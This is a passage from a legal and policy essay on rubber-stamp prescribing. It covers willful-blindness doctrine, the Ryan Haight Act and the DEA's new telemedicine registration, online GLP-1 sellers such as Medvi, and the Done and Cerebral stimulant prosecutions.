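Kahn got a new trial on every count. The IRS's *Physician convicted for prescription drug conspiracy resulting in death* (2023) dates his second conviction to December 2023. The jury found him guilty on 17 of 21 counts and acquitted him on three of the eight counts of unlawful dispensing. He again received 25 years. On appeal, he argued that a registered prescriber cannot be guilty under section 841 at all, much the same argument that Moore had lost with more than fifty years earlier. Federico's court affirmed the convictions in August 2026.

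The Eleventh Circuit, which had decided Ruan and Couch's case on remand, reached a similar result in November 2023 in a case about a Florida pill mill. It upheld two doctors' conspiracy convictions but ordered a new trial for one of them on three counts of unlawful prescribing (Justia, *USA v. Kendrick Eugene Duldulao, et al*, 2023). In that court, conspiracy charges have therefore survived *Ruan* better than charges over individual prescriptions. Conspiracy charges also suit businesses where several people share the work, and prosecutors have since won drug conspiracy convictions against the founder and clinical president of Done, the online stimulant company. The vagueness that concerned Breyer remains. Syfert's *United States v. Moore*, an index of later rulings, quotes a 2025 appeals decision noting that no specific guidelines define the usual course of practice, so courts decide case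 by case.

### A doctor who signs without looking

Moore and Kahn set their own prices and knew what they were selling. A doctor who signs whatever the staff prepare is harder to convict, because he can truthfully deny knowing that a particular patient was addicted or reselling the pills, and after *Ruan* it isn't enough to prove that he should have known.

Criminal law has a category between carelessness and actual knowledge, called deliberate ignorance or willful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court said that the person must believe something is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts treat someone who meets both requirements as if he had known.

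Suppose a competent nurse practitioner at a pain clinic sees the patients and drafts their oxycodone prescriptions, and a doctor signs 150 of them in an hour without opening a chart. If he trusts the nurse practitioner and believes pain clinics normally work this way, he is careless, perhaps grossly so. He could lose his license or be held liable for malpractice, but he probably hasn't committed the federal crime.

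Suppose a pharmacist calls to say that every patient seems to get the same high dose. If the doctor suspects that the clinic is selling drugs and tells the receptionist to stop passing on such calls, that looks like deliberate ignorance. If he instead messages staff to send patients to pharmacies that ask fewer questions, a jury could easily find that he had actual knowledge. The appeals court in *United States v. Rosen* (1978) listed advice to use different drug stores as a warning sign, along with very large quantities, large numbers of prescriptions and a lack of physical examinations.

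The doctor signs at the same speed in each version, so a high volume can prove that he had no time to review the charts, but not what he believed about the patients. Warnings are better evidence of belief. Moore had escaped charges over an earlier treatment program after agreeing to take medical histories, examine patients properly and abide by urine tests, so he could hardly claim not to know what was expected. He admitted at his later trial that he had done none of these things.

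A doctor's attempts to hide his conduct can be as revealing as warnings. When Arizona's medical board investigated Kahn, he and his wife added false information to patient files to make it look as if he had evaluated people before prescribing. A doctor who fakes an examination record presumably knows he should have done the examination. Kahn also made patients sign a statement that he was not a "drug dealer," with a $100,000 penalty if they caused legal trouble for him.

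A simpler argument for convicting the doctor who never looks does not depend on what he suspected about the patients. He knows that he has not looked, and if he also knows that a valid prescription requires his own medical judgment, he knows that he is acting outside the usual course of practice. This argument seems convincing where no clinician has seen the patient. It is weaker where a nurse practitioner has examined the patient, because many legitimate practices rely on such examinations, and the doctor may sincerely think that his signature requires nothing more. Under *Ruan*, the jury decides whether he believed that.

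Two recent appeals show that judges are still willing to let juries consider deliberate ignorance in medical cases. In 2025, an appeals court upheld the fraud convictions of Oliver Jenkins, an Ohio doctor who had challenged the jury instruction on deliberate ignorance, according to Casemine. In August 2026, according to Law.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026), another appeals court upheld a similar instruction against a chiropractor who had billed the work of nurse practitioners and physician assistants under physicians' names. Both are fraud cases, so they offer only indirect guidance on prescriptions.

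### The pharmacist as a second check

The regulation also places a "corresponding responsibility" on the pharmacist who fills a prescription. A pharmacist who knowingly fills an invalid prescription faces the same penalties as the person who wrote it. Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) describes the prescriber and the pharmacist as two gatekeepers. A second gatekeeper is unusual in systems for licensed sign-off. A court clerk who receives a complaint, for example, has no duty to ask whether the lawyer read it.

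Pharmacists do not normally have the patient's chart and cannot repeat the examination, but they can see patterns, such as dozens of customers with identical prescriptions from the same doctor. They can therefore spot a pill mill more easily than a signer who opens one item at a time.

The check failed in Moore's case, where three pharmacies filled all 11,169 prescriptions, an average of more than 3,700 each. In Mobile, Ruan and Couch had their own pharmacy, so the business supposed to question their prescriptions profited from filling them. A second licensed professional adds little protection when both earn money from the same approval.

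The check worked better in Arizona, where some pharmacies stopped filling Kahn's prescriptions, but he responded by opening the Wyoming clinic. When one pharmacist refuses, other pharmacies may still fill the doctor's next prescription unless a licensing board or the police act against him.

*Ruan* may also have weakened the threat of prosecution for pharmacists. FDA Law Blog's *Good Doc, Bad Doc* (2022) notes that the decision has implications for them because of their corresponding duty. A pharmacist who was merely careless probably has much the same defense as a careless doctor.

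### Honest doctors and patients in pain

Many doctors and patient advocates object that these prosecutions have frightened honest prescribers. In *Doctors and Pain Patients Avoid “Ruan” in the Supreme Court*, Rothstein, Dyche and Irzyk (2023) call fear of criminal prosecution a major reason people with chronic pain struggle to get appropriate relief. Singer, a doctor who filed a brief in *Ruan*, said such convictions had left many patients under-treated or abandoned. He thought the lower courts had criminalized what was at worst malpractice.

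Doctors feared prosecution for prescribing narcotics long before the opioid crisis. The *Moore* opinion quotes a federal commission's finding that many doctors, afraid of prosecution, refused to use narcotics to treat addicts and mostly shunned them as patients. Congress responded in 1970 by having the health secretary define proper methods of addiction treatment, so that doctors who followed them would be safe from prosecution.

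There is also evidence that prosecutors have had trouble convicting even flagrant offenders. A 1973 Senate report, which the Court cited in *Moore*, gave Moore's conviction as an example of how such cases succeeded only "in the most aggravated of circumstances," after long undercover work. Kahn's haggling and falsified files were very different from an honest dispute about doses. But doctors can be afraid even if few honest ones go to prison, because an investigation can ruin a practice without a conviction.

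It is hard to say how much of the under-treatment comes from this fear, because the federal dose guidelines gave doctors a separate reason to prescribe less. Lynn Webster, a former president of the American Academy of Pain Medicine, thought that *Ruan* would relieve doctors who try in good faith to help their patients, according to Criminal Legal News' *SCOTUS Announces Government Must Prove Physicians 841 Prosecutions Knowingly and Intentionally Exceeded*. That is probably somewhat optimistic, because a jury still has to believe the doctor, and medical boards can act without proving a crime. The outcomes for Ruan, Couch and Kahn suggest that serious offenders can still be punished under the higher standard of proof.

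The objection is strongest when prosecutors rely mainly on high doses, since a careful doctor may have good reasons to prescribe them. It is weaker against a penalty for signing without any review, because a doctor can avoid that penalty by examining the patient and reading the chart. A busy doctor can also avoid it by refusing to take pain patients.

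## Online questionnaires and the in-person examination rule

In the late 1990s, websites began selling prescription drugs to people who had never met the prescribing doctor. The customer chose a drug and filled in a medical questionnaire, a doctor elsewhere approved the form, and a pharmacy mailed the pills. Because customers didn't have to be within traveling distance of the doctor, as they do with a pill mill, one doctor could sign for people across the country.

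One of those customers was Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old from California who died in 2001 from an overdose of the opioid painkiller Vicodin. An online pharmacy had sold it to him on a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him in person. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which registers prescribers of controlled substances, describes the case in *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026). A doctor who works from a form knows only what the customer typed, so a teenager can give a false age or make up a complaint.

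### The Ryan Haight Act

Congress responded with the Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2008. Its main provision, 21 U.S.C. 829(e), forbids practitioners from prescribing a controlled substance over the internet unless they have medically evaluated the patient in person at least once. The patient must be physically present with the practitioner, although other health professionals may carry out parts of the evaluation.

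If a practitioner has ever examined a patient in person, the Act no longer applies to the two of them and federal law requires no further visits, according to Foley & Lardner's *DEA Special Registration For Telemedicine Rule* (2026). A doctor who examined someone in 2012 could therefore prescribe to that person by video in 2026 without breaking this rule, though state law may be stricter.

A prescription must still meet the older test of legitimate medical purpose and usual professional practice, and Congress added that one in-person evaluation does not by itself show that it does. The great advantage of also requiring a meeting is that investigators can check whether it took place. This helps prosecutors prove the knowledge required under *Ruan*, because a doctor might honestly misjudge the standards of professional practice but will rarely be mistaken about whether he has met the patient.

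The Act makes an exception for seven forms of telemedicine. In two of them, the patient must still be physically in a registered hospital or clinic, or with another registered practitioner, during the remote consultation. Others cover the Indian Health Service, emergencies at the Department of Veterans Affairs, declared public health emergencies, and any other circumstances the agencies define by regulation. The last is for practitioners who hold a "special registration," which Congress left the DEA to design, and the agency took 18 years to do it. Mondaq's *DEA Appears Close To Finalizing Telemedicine Special Registration* (2026) recounts that the agency missed an October 2019 deadline that Congress had set the year before.

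### The waiver and its replacement

In March 2020 the DEA suspended the in-person requirement under the public health emergency. Any registered practitioner could prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V to a new patient after a live video consultation. A questionnaire alone was still not enough, but the change allowed companies that sold stimulant prescriptions by subscription to grow quickly.

In February 2023 the agency proposed to let practitioners prescribe limited quantities of some drugs without an in-person visit. It received a record 38,000 comments, many of them about patients who would struggle to reach a doctor's office. It then repeatedly extended the waiver instead. Holland & Knight's *DEA Finalizes Special Registration For Telemedicine* (2026) lists the dates of the extensions.

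| Extension | Issued | Waiver runs until |
|---|---|---|
| First | May 2023 | November 2023, with another year for existing telemedicine patients |
| Second | October 2023 | December 31, 2024 |
| Third | November 2024 | December 31, 2025 |
| Fourth | December 31, 2025 | December 31, 2026 |

The fourth extension appeared just before the midnight deadline, according to the American Telemedicine Association's *In a Major Win for Telehealth* (2025). Patients who depended on the waiver had spent that year not knowing whether their prescriptions would continue.

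In January 2025, the DEA proposed a design for the special registration. It would have required online platforms to register along with the clinicians, limited telemedicine prescriptions to less than half of a clinician's Schedule II prescriptions, and required the clinician to be in the same state as the patient when prescribing those drugs. After receiving 6,475 comments, the agency published a final rule on December 2, 2026, without any of these provisions. It concluded that the cap and the same-state requirement could cut patients off from care.

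The final rule takes effect on January 1, 2027. It creates two special registrations, one for Schedules III to V and an advanced one that also covers Schedule II. Only practitioners in seven fields, including psychiatry, hospice care and oncology, can obtain the advanced registration. Clinicians must hold a live video consultation for every prescription, except for some opioid addiction drugs. They must also verify the patient's identity and check state databases of earlier prescriptions. The waiver will end gradually. Any DEA-registered practitioner may continue prescribing by live video without a prior in-person examination until August 15, 2027, and anyone who has applied for a special registration by then may continue while the application is pending.

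A live call makes it impossible to approve hundreds of new patients an hour. But the safeguards that Holland & Knight describes include no minimum length for the call and no daily limit on calls. To get the basic registration, clinicians must have a "legitimate need" to prescribe this way, and their own statement is sufficient proof. They won't have to report their yearly prescription volumes until 2032, although pharmacies must begin reporting some totals in 2028.

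Dropping the platform registration may matter most. A platform can design the review queue and set clinicians' pay and daily targets, yet the rule requires only that clinicians disclose their affiliation with it. The abandoned cap would have affected these businesses more directly, because a doctor who only signed stimulant prescriptions from an online queue would have exceeded it immediately. But a careful psychiatrist who treats patients only by video would also have exceeded it, which is a good reason to object to the cap.

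*DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that telehealth lobbyists think some of the remaining provisions could still restrict access. Clinicians need a separate DEA registration for each state where they have patients, at $55 a state for three years, according to Psychiatric Times' *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (2026). The fees for all 50 states would total $2,750, which is trivial for a large company. The paperwork is probably a bigger burden for a psychiatrist who works alone.

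### Prescribing from a form

The Act covers only controlled substances, so it does not apply to the usual drugs for hair loss and erectile dysfunction, or to the injectable GLP-1 weight-loss drugs semaglutide and tirzepatide. For these drugs, state law determines whether a patient has to speak to anyone.

Since 2020, California law has allowed a questionnaire to serve as the examination if the clinician meets the usual standard of care, but under Arkansas law an internet questionnaire alone cannot establish the professional relationship that prescribing requires. A national seller can adapt to both laws. A spokesperson for Ro, a large telehealth company, said in a story republished by POZ that the company holds a live conversation when state law requires it or when the patient or clinician asks for one. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) notes that a few states also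 let companies test AI-supported prescribing under defined human oversight.

The best recent evidence on asynchronous prescribing, in which the clinician works from a form or messages, is a test purchase study by Chetty and colleagues, published in JAMA in July 2026. Between August and December 2025, a researcher posed as a patient on 49 websites selling GLP-1 drugs. The invented patient, who qualified for the drugs, was a 28-year-old man with a body mass index of 35, high blood pressure and prediabetes, according to George Washington University's *The Online GLP-1 Marketplace* (2026).

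His purchases followed much the same course on most sites:

1. He filled in a questionnaire. Nearly every site asked about medical conditions, medicines and allergies, but only 27 asked about eating disorders, which these drugs can worsen.
2. Some sites also wanted a photograph of his whole body or of a scale, so that someone could check the weight he had entered.
3. A clinician received the form. Only 13 sites required a video visit and three a phone call. Where there was a conversation, its median length was nine minutes, according to Drug Topics (2026).
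4. The clinician approved the prescription on 45 of the 49 sites, usually within a day.
5. On 34 sites, approval automatically charged the patient and shipped the drug, without asking him to confirm the order.

AJMC's *Online GLP-1 Sellers Often Skip Clinician Oversight* (2026) gives most of these figures. The high approval rate proves little, because a careful doctor might well have approved this patient too. The study did not include a patient whose answers should have disqualified him, which would have been a much better test of whether anyone read the form. Approval time is also an imperfect measure, because a form approved after a day may have spent 23 hours in a queue and received one minute of attention. But two orders were approved in five minutes or less, so their reviews cannot have taken longer than that.

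Other findings are harder to explain if the clinicians reviewed carefully. Nine sites required a full-body or scale photo as independent evidence of the patient's weight, but issued a prescription after he sent only a picture of his upper body. Three clinicians prescribed to the same patient through two or more websites, so either they did not recognize him or they did not regard the duplicate as a reason to stop. A clinician's review also offers little protection if the seller can overrule it to avoid losing a sale. On one site, a clinician refused to prescribe, but the company reversed the refusal and issued the drug after the patient asked for a refund.

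The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) makes a more serious allegation against Hims & Hers, one of the largest sellers. In a complaint it amended with seven states in November 2026, it alleges that the company did not properly tell customers what submitting the intake form would do. Goodwin Procter's *FTC And Seven States File Amended Complaint Against Telehealth Provider* (2026) reports that, according to the agencies, the company advertised a consultation to find the right treatment, but submitting the form led to a charge, a subscription and a prescription sent for filling. Hims & Hers disputes the claims and called them "an effort to generate headlines at our expense," according to WUSF's *Telehealth companies keep exposing customers' medical data. What should they do?* (2026). The case concerns billing and privacy, and no court has ruled on how well the clinicians reviewed the forms.

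### Medvi

The owner of such a business has to build little of it, as Medvi, a seller of weight-loss drugs, shows. In April 2026 the New York Times profiled its founder, Matthew Gallagher, who had used ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools to set it up. Gallagher and his brother were the only full-time employees, and the company also used contractors. It took in $401 million from 250,000 customers in 2025 and made a profit of about $65 million, according to Telecare Aware's *NY Times’ highly questionable but glowing–and viral–portrait of AI-created GLP-1 e-prescriber* (2026).

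Gallagher obtained doctors from two outside companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, rather than replacing them with AI. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) explains that these companies also handled pharmacies, shipping and compliance. Medvi's website states that OpenLoop's clinicians "retain the decision to prescribe." Buntz gives no figures for how long they spend on a form or how many patients they refuse, and without such figures it is impossible to say whether their approvals are nominal. *Sleaze at Scale*, by Harrison Dupré, quotes a critical description of the company as an "automated GLP-1 prescription mill." Gallagher rejects the comparison with pill mills because a doctor prescribes the drugs, but that answers the criticism only if the doctor exercises judgment.

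Cost would have been a weak excuse for skipping the review. Nine minutes of a doctor's time for each of the 250,000 customers comes to 37,500 hours, or a year's work for about 19 full-time doctors. At $150 an hour, that is $5.6 million, less than a tenth of the 2025 profit. Refills would add to the cost, but Medvi earned about $1,600 per customer, whereas a collection law firm may earn very little on each suit. A seller with margins like these has more to lose from doctors refusing to prescribe than from slow reviews.

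The regulators' charges were about how Medvi's drugs were marketed, and did not concern the doctors' work either. On February 20, 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent Medvi a warning letter about its compounded drugs, which a pharmacy mixes itself and the FDA has not approved. According to Buntz, the FDA objected that the website made Medvi look like the maker of the drugs and that phrases such as "same active ingredient as Wegovy" falsely implied FDA approval. Medvi replied that the site belonged to a marketing affiliate and that Medvi had never received a letter from the agency. But the letter was addressed to Medvi, at a Medvi email address.

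The agency seems to have worked from what sellers put online. FDA's *Viv Health, Inc. dba VIV RX* (2026), a letter sent to another seller the same day, opens by stating that officials had reviewed the company's website. In March the FDA announced 30 more letters to telehealth companies, again over misleading claims. A seller could correct every advertisement without changing its review queue.

Compounding nevertheless makes the prescriber's signature more important. Pharmacies generally may not copy an approved drug unless it is in short supply, and the FDA had declared both GLP-1 shortages over by February 2025. Many sellers then switched to "personalized" versions, for example with added vitamin B12. In April 2026 the FDA warned that such a product may still count as a copy unless the prescriber documents a significant difference for the particular patient. The law therefore calls for an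 individual medical reason for a product that companies sell in bulk. Chetty and colleagues found that sellers of compounded drugs were more likely to ask leading questions about personalized doses or supplements. The answers to such questions can supply the medical reason before a clinician opens the file.

Outside medical companies also make it harder to see who is responsible. A customer's lawsuit against OpenLoop and a pharmacy alleges that Medvi is one of dozens of storefronts in OpenLoop's network. AJMC also cites reporting that many of the brands that received FDA letters share affiliated medical groups. If several brands use the same clinicians, a customer who is refused on one site and tries another may be sent to the same clinicians again.

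### What one meeting adds

An in-person meeting can give a doctor information that no form contains. The doctor can see roughly how old the patient is, weigh him and notice if he is intoxicated. But the doctor still has to use that information, and Moore, the methadone prescriber, regularly failed to do so.

The rule's effect on volume is more certain. A doctor who spends 15 minutes with each new patient can see 32 in an eight-hour day, while one who spends 30 seconds on each form can approve 960. Patients seen in person must also be able to travel to the office. These limits would have ruined the early internet pharmacies even if their doctors had been no more careful in person.

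However, the Act slows only the intake of new patients. A doctor who saw 32 new patients a day for 250 working days would end the year with 8,000 patients to whom the Act no longer applied. Signing a monthly refill for each of them, at 30 seconds per refill, would take about 67 hours a month, well within a full-time job. The single meeting does nothing to ensure that the doctor considers any of those refills.

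The rule burdens patients as well as careless sellers. DEA (2026) itself argues that telemedicine helps people in rural areas, the elderly and people with limited mobility. For someone who lives hours from the nearest psychiatrist, a required in-person visit may mean no treatment. According to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’*, supporters of compounded weight-loss drugs make a similar argument about access and add that the drugs are cheaper.

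There is also evidence that remote prescribing can work well. Jones and colleagues reported in JAMA Psychiatry in 2022 that Medicare patients who received telehealth care for opioid addiction during the pandemic were more likely to stay on medication and less likely to need treatment for an overdose. Patients who were already doing better may have been more likely to use telehealth, so telehealth may not have caused the difference. In another study, more than 50,000 telehealth patients taking GLP-1 drugs lost an average of 8.9 percent of their weight within three months. That suggests the drugs work when clinicians prescribe them remotely, but an average would not reveal the few patients whom a careful doctor should have refused.

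How much contact a patient needs probably depends on whether the patient knows the deciding facts and will report them truthfully. The most dangerous mistake with the erectile dysfunction drug sildenafil is to combine it with nitrates, a type of heart medicine. Most patients know whether they take heart medicine and have little reason to lie about it, so a good questionnaire and a clinician who reads it may be enough. Someone with an eating disorder who wants a weight-loss drug, or someone who plans to resell oxycodone, has a strong reason to give whatever answers lead to approval. In those cases, a live conversation or an examination gives the clinician a chance to notice what the form does not show.

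## Subscription stimulant prescribing at Done and Cerebral

Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) makes it hard for people to concentrate or sit still. Doctors often treat it with stimulants such as Adderall, which help many patients but can be addictive. After the Drug Enforcement Administration waived its requirement for an in-person examination in March 2020, a company could recruit a patient, arrange a video call and send an Adderall prescription to a pharmacy entirely online. Two companies, Done and Cerebral, sold this service for a monthly fee.

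A subscription business loses money when customers leave, and customers who came for a stimulant may well cancel if they don't get one. In October 2021, Cerebral's executives found that retention was about 5 to 8 percent higher among ADHD patients on a controlled drug than among those on a non-controlled one, as the company later admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice (2024).

### How Done produced a prescription

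DEA's *Digital Health Company Founder/CEO & Clinical President Sentenced in $100M Adderall Distribution* (2026) summarizes the trial evidence against Done's founder and chief executive, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, the psychiatrist David Brody. The summary is the prosecution's account, but the jury convicted them both.

Done spent more than $40 million on social media advertising. Some ads suggested that people who had trouble focusing because of age or working from home had ADHD. The company also bought search ads aimed at people who wanted Adderall without a legal prescription, according to DEA's *Digital Health Company Cofounder/CEO and Clinical President Convicted in $100M Adderall Distribution*. Many patients therefore arrived with a diagnosis and a drug already in mind, and some presumably cared only about the drug. Clinicians need to be more suspicious than usual with such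 patients, which takes time.

Done capped the first visit at half the length of a typical examination or less. No blood test can confirm ADHD, so the clinician has to ask about the patient's history and rule out conditions that resemble it, such as anxiety or bipolar disorder, which a stimulant can make worse. A short call may give the clinician enough time to hear the patient's complaint but not to check it. Done also pressed clinicians to prescribe stimulants to people the clinicians did not believe had ADHD.

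After the first visit, the patient moved to what Done called "auto-refill." Pharmacies may not refill a Schedule II prescription, so each monthly refill was legally a new prescription that needed a prescriber's signature. The prescriber signed based on an automatic monthly request, which did not show whether the patient was sleeping, had high blood pressure or had become psychotic.

Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Prescribers kept authorizing the drug for patients in involuntary psychiatric holds and, in some cases, for patients who had died. When a patient had died, the message cannot have reflected the patient's request, and one phone call would probably have revealed the death.

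Some clinicians at Done earned up to $60,000 a month by signing a refill every 30 seconds. Done refused to pay for follow-up treatment, so a nurse practitioner who spent 20 minutes asking a patient about side effects earned nothing for that time, when they could have signed 40 prescriptions.

Done fired clinicians who refused to go along, forbade the others to discharge patients, and offered a second opinion to patients who complained about being denied Adderall. A clinician who refused a prescription could therefore lose their job, and the patient might still get the drug.

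A conscientious prescriber could still open the record, call the patient and refuse to prescribe, but that work would have been unpaid and could lead to dismissal. Over time, such a company will tend to keep the clinicians most willing to sign, so it needs to put less pressure on those who remain.

### Brody's refills and the warnings

Brody personally prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 Done members, about 60 pills each, without evaluating any of them or reading any of their records. If each member received one prescription and he spent 30 seconds on it, this would have taken about 55 hours.

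Brody admitted that a refill took him only 30 seconds because he never checked the records, and he did not already know these patients. He told Ruthia He that his dream job at Done would let him make money without ever having to see or talk to a patient.

Done's own clinical leaders warned its executives that they could face "legal consequences." When staff raised concerns, Ruthia He promised a luxury car to the "first person to get arrested." When a prescriber asked whether Done's practices were legal, Brody told her to prescribe "no matter what and not worry about going to jail." Three mothers testified that Done had ignored their attempts to stop it from prescribing to their children.

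The clinicians who signed are liable too. In October, STL.News' *Dr. Jonathan Decker Convicted in 2 Million Stimulant Pill Scheme* (2026) reported that a federal jury in Michigan had convicted Decker on seven of 11 counts. He had prescribed more than two million stimulant pills through Done and received more than $1 million. According to prosecutors, he prescribed Adderall to a patient with schizophrenia even though the patient's mother had warned him that it worsened the psychotic symptoms. He also prescribed methamphetamine, which can be legally prescribed, to a patient with an active substance use disorder who told him that several pharmacies had refused to fill it. Decker was the eleventh person convicted in the Done investigation, and his lawyer said he would appeal.

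### Pharmacies and insurers

Pharmacists have their own duty not to fill invalid prescriptions, and some acted on it. In 2022, after press reports that Done made Adderall too easy to get, national pharmacy chains began blocking its prescriptions. Ruthia He and Brody answered with false claims about Done's compliance measures.

Done's prescribers worked through an affiliated company, Done Health, which Brody purportedly owned, so a pharmacy could refuse all of them together. The indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Digital Health Company and Medical Practice Indicted in $100M Adderall Distribution Scheme* alleges that Done then incorporated a Florida practice, Mindful Mental Wellness, to get prescriptions past the pharmacies that had blocked Done's affiliates. When Arizona pharmacies turned Kahn away, he had to open a clinic in another state, but an online company could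 try again under a new name with the same patients and software.

Insurers had a separate check called prior authorization, in which the provider must justify a drug before the insurer will pay for it. Done falsely stated in its requests that it followed the standard psychiatric criteria for ADHD, tested patients' urine for drugs and had already tried non-stimulant medicines without success. Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers paid about $12.3 million. The check relied on Done's own description of its care, so it could not protect insurers against false statements.

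### The verdict and the defense

In November 2025, a San Francisco jury convicted Ruthia He and Brody of conspiracy to distribute controlled substances, four counts of distributing them, and conspiracy to commit health care fraud. It also convicted Ruthia He of conspiracy to obstruct justice. She had told employees to move sensitive discussions to encrypted apps after the company received a grand jury subpoena. She had also deleted incriminating documents and moved operations to China.

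On July 7, 2026, the judge sentenced Ruthia He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million. Their prison terms are much shorter than the 20 to 25 years that Ruan, Couch and Kahn received for prescribing opioids, although Done distributed over 37 million pills. One likely reason is that opioids are generally more lethal than stimulants, and one of Kahn's patients had died.

In addition to their fines, the two executives have to give up more than $90 million in company revenue, according to Legal Reader's *Michigan Doctor Convicted in Stimulant Distribution Case*. Done took in a little over $100 million, so the order would recover most of its revenue if the government can collect the money.

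After the arrests in June 2024, Done said in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Telehealth Founder Convicted of Running Adderall Pill Mill* that it strongly disagreed with the charges, that it supported clinicians as they exercised "independent clinical judgment," and that tens of thousands of Americans relied on it for care. The defense has some merit, because a licensed clinician signed every prescription and had the legal power to refuse, but firing clinicians who refuse undermines it. News coverage through early October 2026 mentioned no appeal by either executive, and the charges against the company itself were still pending.

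### Platform design as evidence of drug distribution

Stempel, reporting the verdict for Reuters, called the case the first federal prosecution of alleged illegal drug distribution by a telehealth company. Ruthia He had no medical training, wrote no prescriptions and examined no patients, so prosecutors had to connect her to prescriptions that other people had signed. After *Ruan*, they also had to prove that she knew those prescriptions were unauthorized.

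The platform's design helped with both. Federal law treats someone who deliberately helps to bring about a crime as guilty of it, and Ruthia He was ultimately responsible for approving Done's clinical practices. An executive usually cannot know whether a particular patient needs Adderall, but one who replaces follow-up visits with an automatic message, and refuses to pay for the visits, knows that many patients will get the drug without a visit. If clinical leaders have also told her that this is illegal, she will find it very hard to claim that she thought she was running an ordinary medical practice.

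This kind of evidence is also easier for prosecutors to use. A case against a single doctor can turn into a dispute between experts over each patient's chart. A pay scale or a refill feature applies to thousands of patients at once, and the company usually has written records of who chose it and why.

AGG's *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking*, a law firm's analysis of the case, concludes that having a licensed clinician sign each prescription "may not be enough" to protect a company. It lists subscriptions, automatic refills, visit limits and volume-based pay as features that prosecutors may use to show an intent to distribute drugs. Many lawful medical businesses also use one or more of these features, so their presence alone does not amount to drug trafficking.

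The jury also heard about the ignored warnings, the false statements to insurers, the attempt to evade pharmacy blocks and the deleted messages, so no one can tell from the verdict how much the design contributed to it. A company with the same refill button but truthful insurance forms and paid follow-up visits would be much harder to prosecute.

### Cerebral's prescription targets

Cerebral pressured its clinicians mainly through statistics. In a November 2024 non-prosecution agreement, the U.S. Attorney's Office in Brooklyn agreed not to charge the company if it met certain conditions. Cerebral accepted the agreement's statement of facts as true, so it is less open to dispute than a prosecutor's summary of a trial.

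Cerebral tracked the share of patients on a medication plan who received a prescription after their first 30-minute visit. In 2021, the chief executive learned that this share had fallen from about 95 percent in January to 91 percent in March. He ordered staff to bring it back to 95 percent and called this the company's "HIGHEST PRIORITY." The target had no basis in medical research, and Cerebral did not consult its clinical advisory board about it. Some executives knew there were good reasons not to prescribe at a first visit, such as a patient wanting time to think or seeking drugs.

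Managers called 45 clinicians to discuss their prescribing rates. If more than 20 percent of a clinician's patients left the first visit without a prescription, a supervisor had to ask whether there was a valid clinical reason, and could issue a disciplinary flag. From January 2022, supervisors could earn bonuses for raising the prescribing rate among the clinicians they supervised, although only two people ever received a bonus, each for $1,500.

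The second statistic was the share of patients with ADHD and no other condition who were taking a stimulant. In November 2021 it was 52.7 percent of 2,128 patients, and Cerebral set out to raise it to "near 100%." It emailed more than 500 clinicians and flagged over 1,700 patient charts for review. In the emails, it suggested that clinicians consider switching the patient to a first-line treatment or amending the diagnostic codes to justify the existing treatment. By Cerebral's own count, one month's emails led clinicians to prescribe medication to 240 patients who would not otherwise have received it.

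This campaign is harder to judge than Done's refills. Stimulants are usually the first treatment doctors try for adults with ADHD, so a clinic that prescribes them to only half of those patients may be treating some of them badly. A medical director with no interest in revenue might have sent a similar email. But Cerebral's executives had just calculated how stimulants affected retention, and clinicians had told them that some patients probably did not have ADHD and became "very angry" when refused.

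The payments also favored stimulants. Cerebral paid clinicians an extra $10 for checking a state database of earlier prescriptions each time they prescribed or refilled a stimulant for ADHD, but nothing for the same check on patients with other conditions. It paid nurses who filled in for absent clinicians $25 for each prescription of a controlled drug and $10 for any other.

A patient whose clinician refused could also ask for another clinician, and more than 2,000 duplicate accounts let the same person see several. At least one patient obtained stimulants from multiple Cerebral clinicians after the company had flagged that patient for misusing the drugs.

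### Why Cerebral avoided prosecution

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million* gives the official reasons, which mostly concern what the company did once it was in trouble. But Cerebral's clinicians had also worked under different conditions from Done's.

| | Done | Cerebral |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | Half the usual length or less | 30 minutes |
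| Follow-up for stimulant patients | Unpaid, with a monthly automatic message in its place | Required by policy, in 15-minute appointments |
| Clinicians' pay | Up to $60,000 a month for signing refills | Usually $35 to $45 a visit, plus $10 per stimulant prescription |
| Clinicians who held back | Lost their jobs or were never hired | Faced coaching and possible disciplinary flags |
| Response to investigators | Deleted records and moved operations abroad | Cooperated |

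Cerebral dismissed its chief executive in May 2022, stopped prescribing controlled drugs to nearly all new patients two days later, and stopped prescribing them altogether that October. Prosecutors gave it no credit for reporting itself, because they had learned of the misconduct from other sources.

The company gave up $3,652,000, roughly the extra ADHD revenue that prosecutors attributed to stimulant prescriptions. Prosecutors deferred a further fine of $2,922,000 because Cerebral could not afford it, and will waive the fine at the end of the 30-month agreement unless the company breaks the terms or its finances improve. Cerebral therefore returned its gains but may never pay a penalty on top of them. (Healthcare Dive notes that it had separately agreed that spring to pay more than $7 million to settle allegations by the Federal Trade Commission.)

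Cerebral's clinicians deserve some credit for the milder outcome. Despite the targets, the share of first visits that ended in a prescription fell to about 83 percent by December 2021 and did not recover. Some clinicians complained that the company was pressuring them to push pills, and managers "had to step back" from enforcing the target. The decline suggests that many clinicians were still making their own decisions, though it does not prove that each decision was sound.

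### Patients who lost access

In *Telehealth stimulant conviction*, Lesaca (2025), a psychiatrist with more than 40 years of experience, argues that Done's failure should not discredit remote psychiatry. He calls ADHD a real and often life-altering condition and says that many clinicians treat patients carefully online every day. Remote visits can overcome distance, cost and the shame of being seen at a clinic. Some of Done's customers surely had ADHD, even if the company did little to find out which ones.

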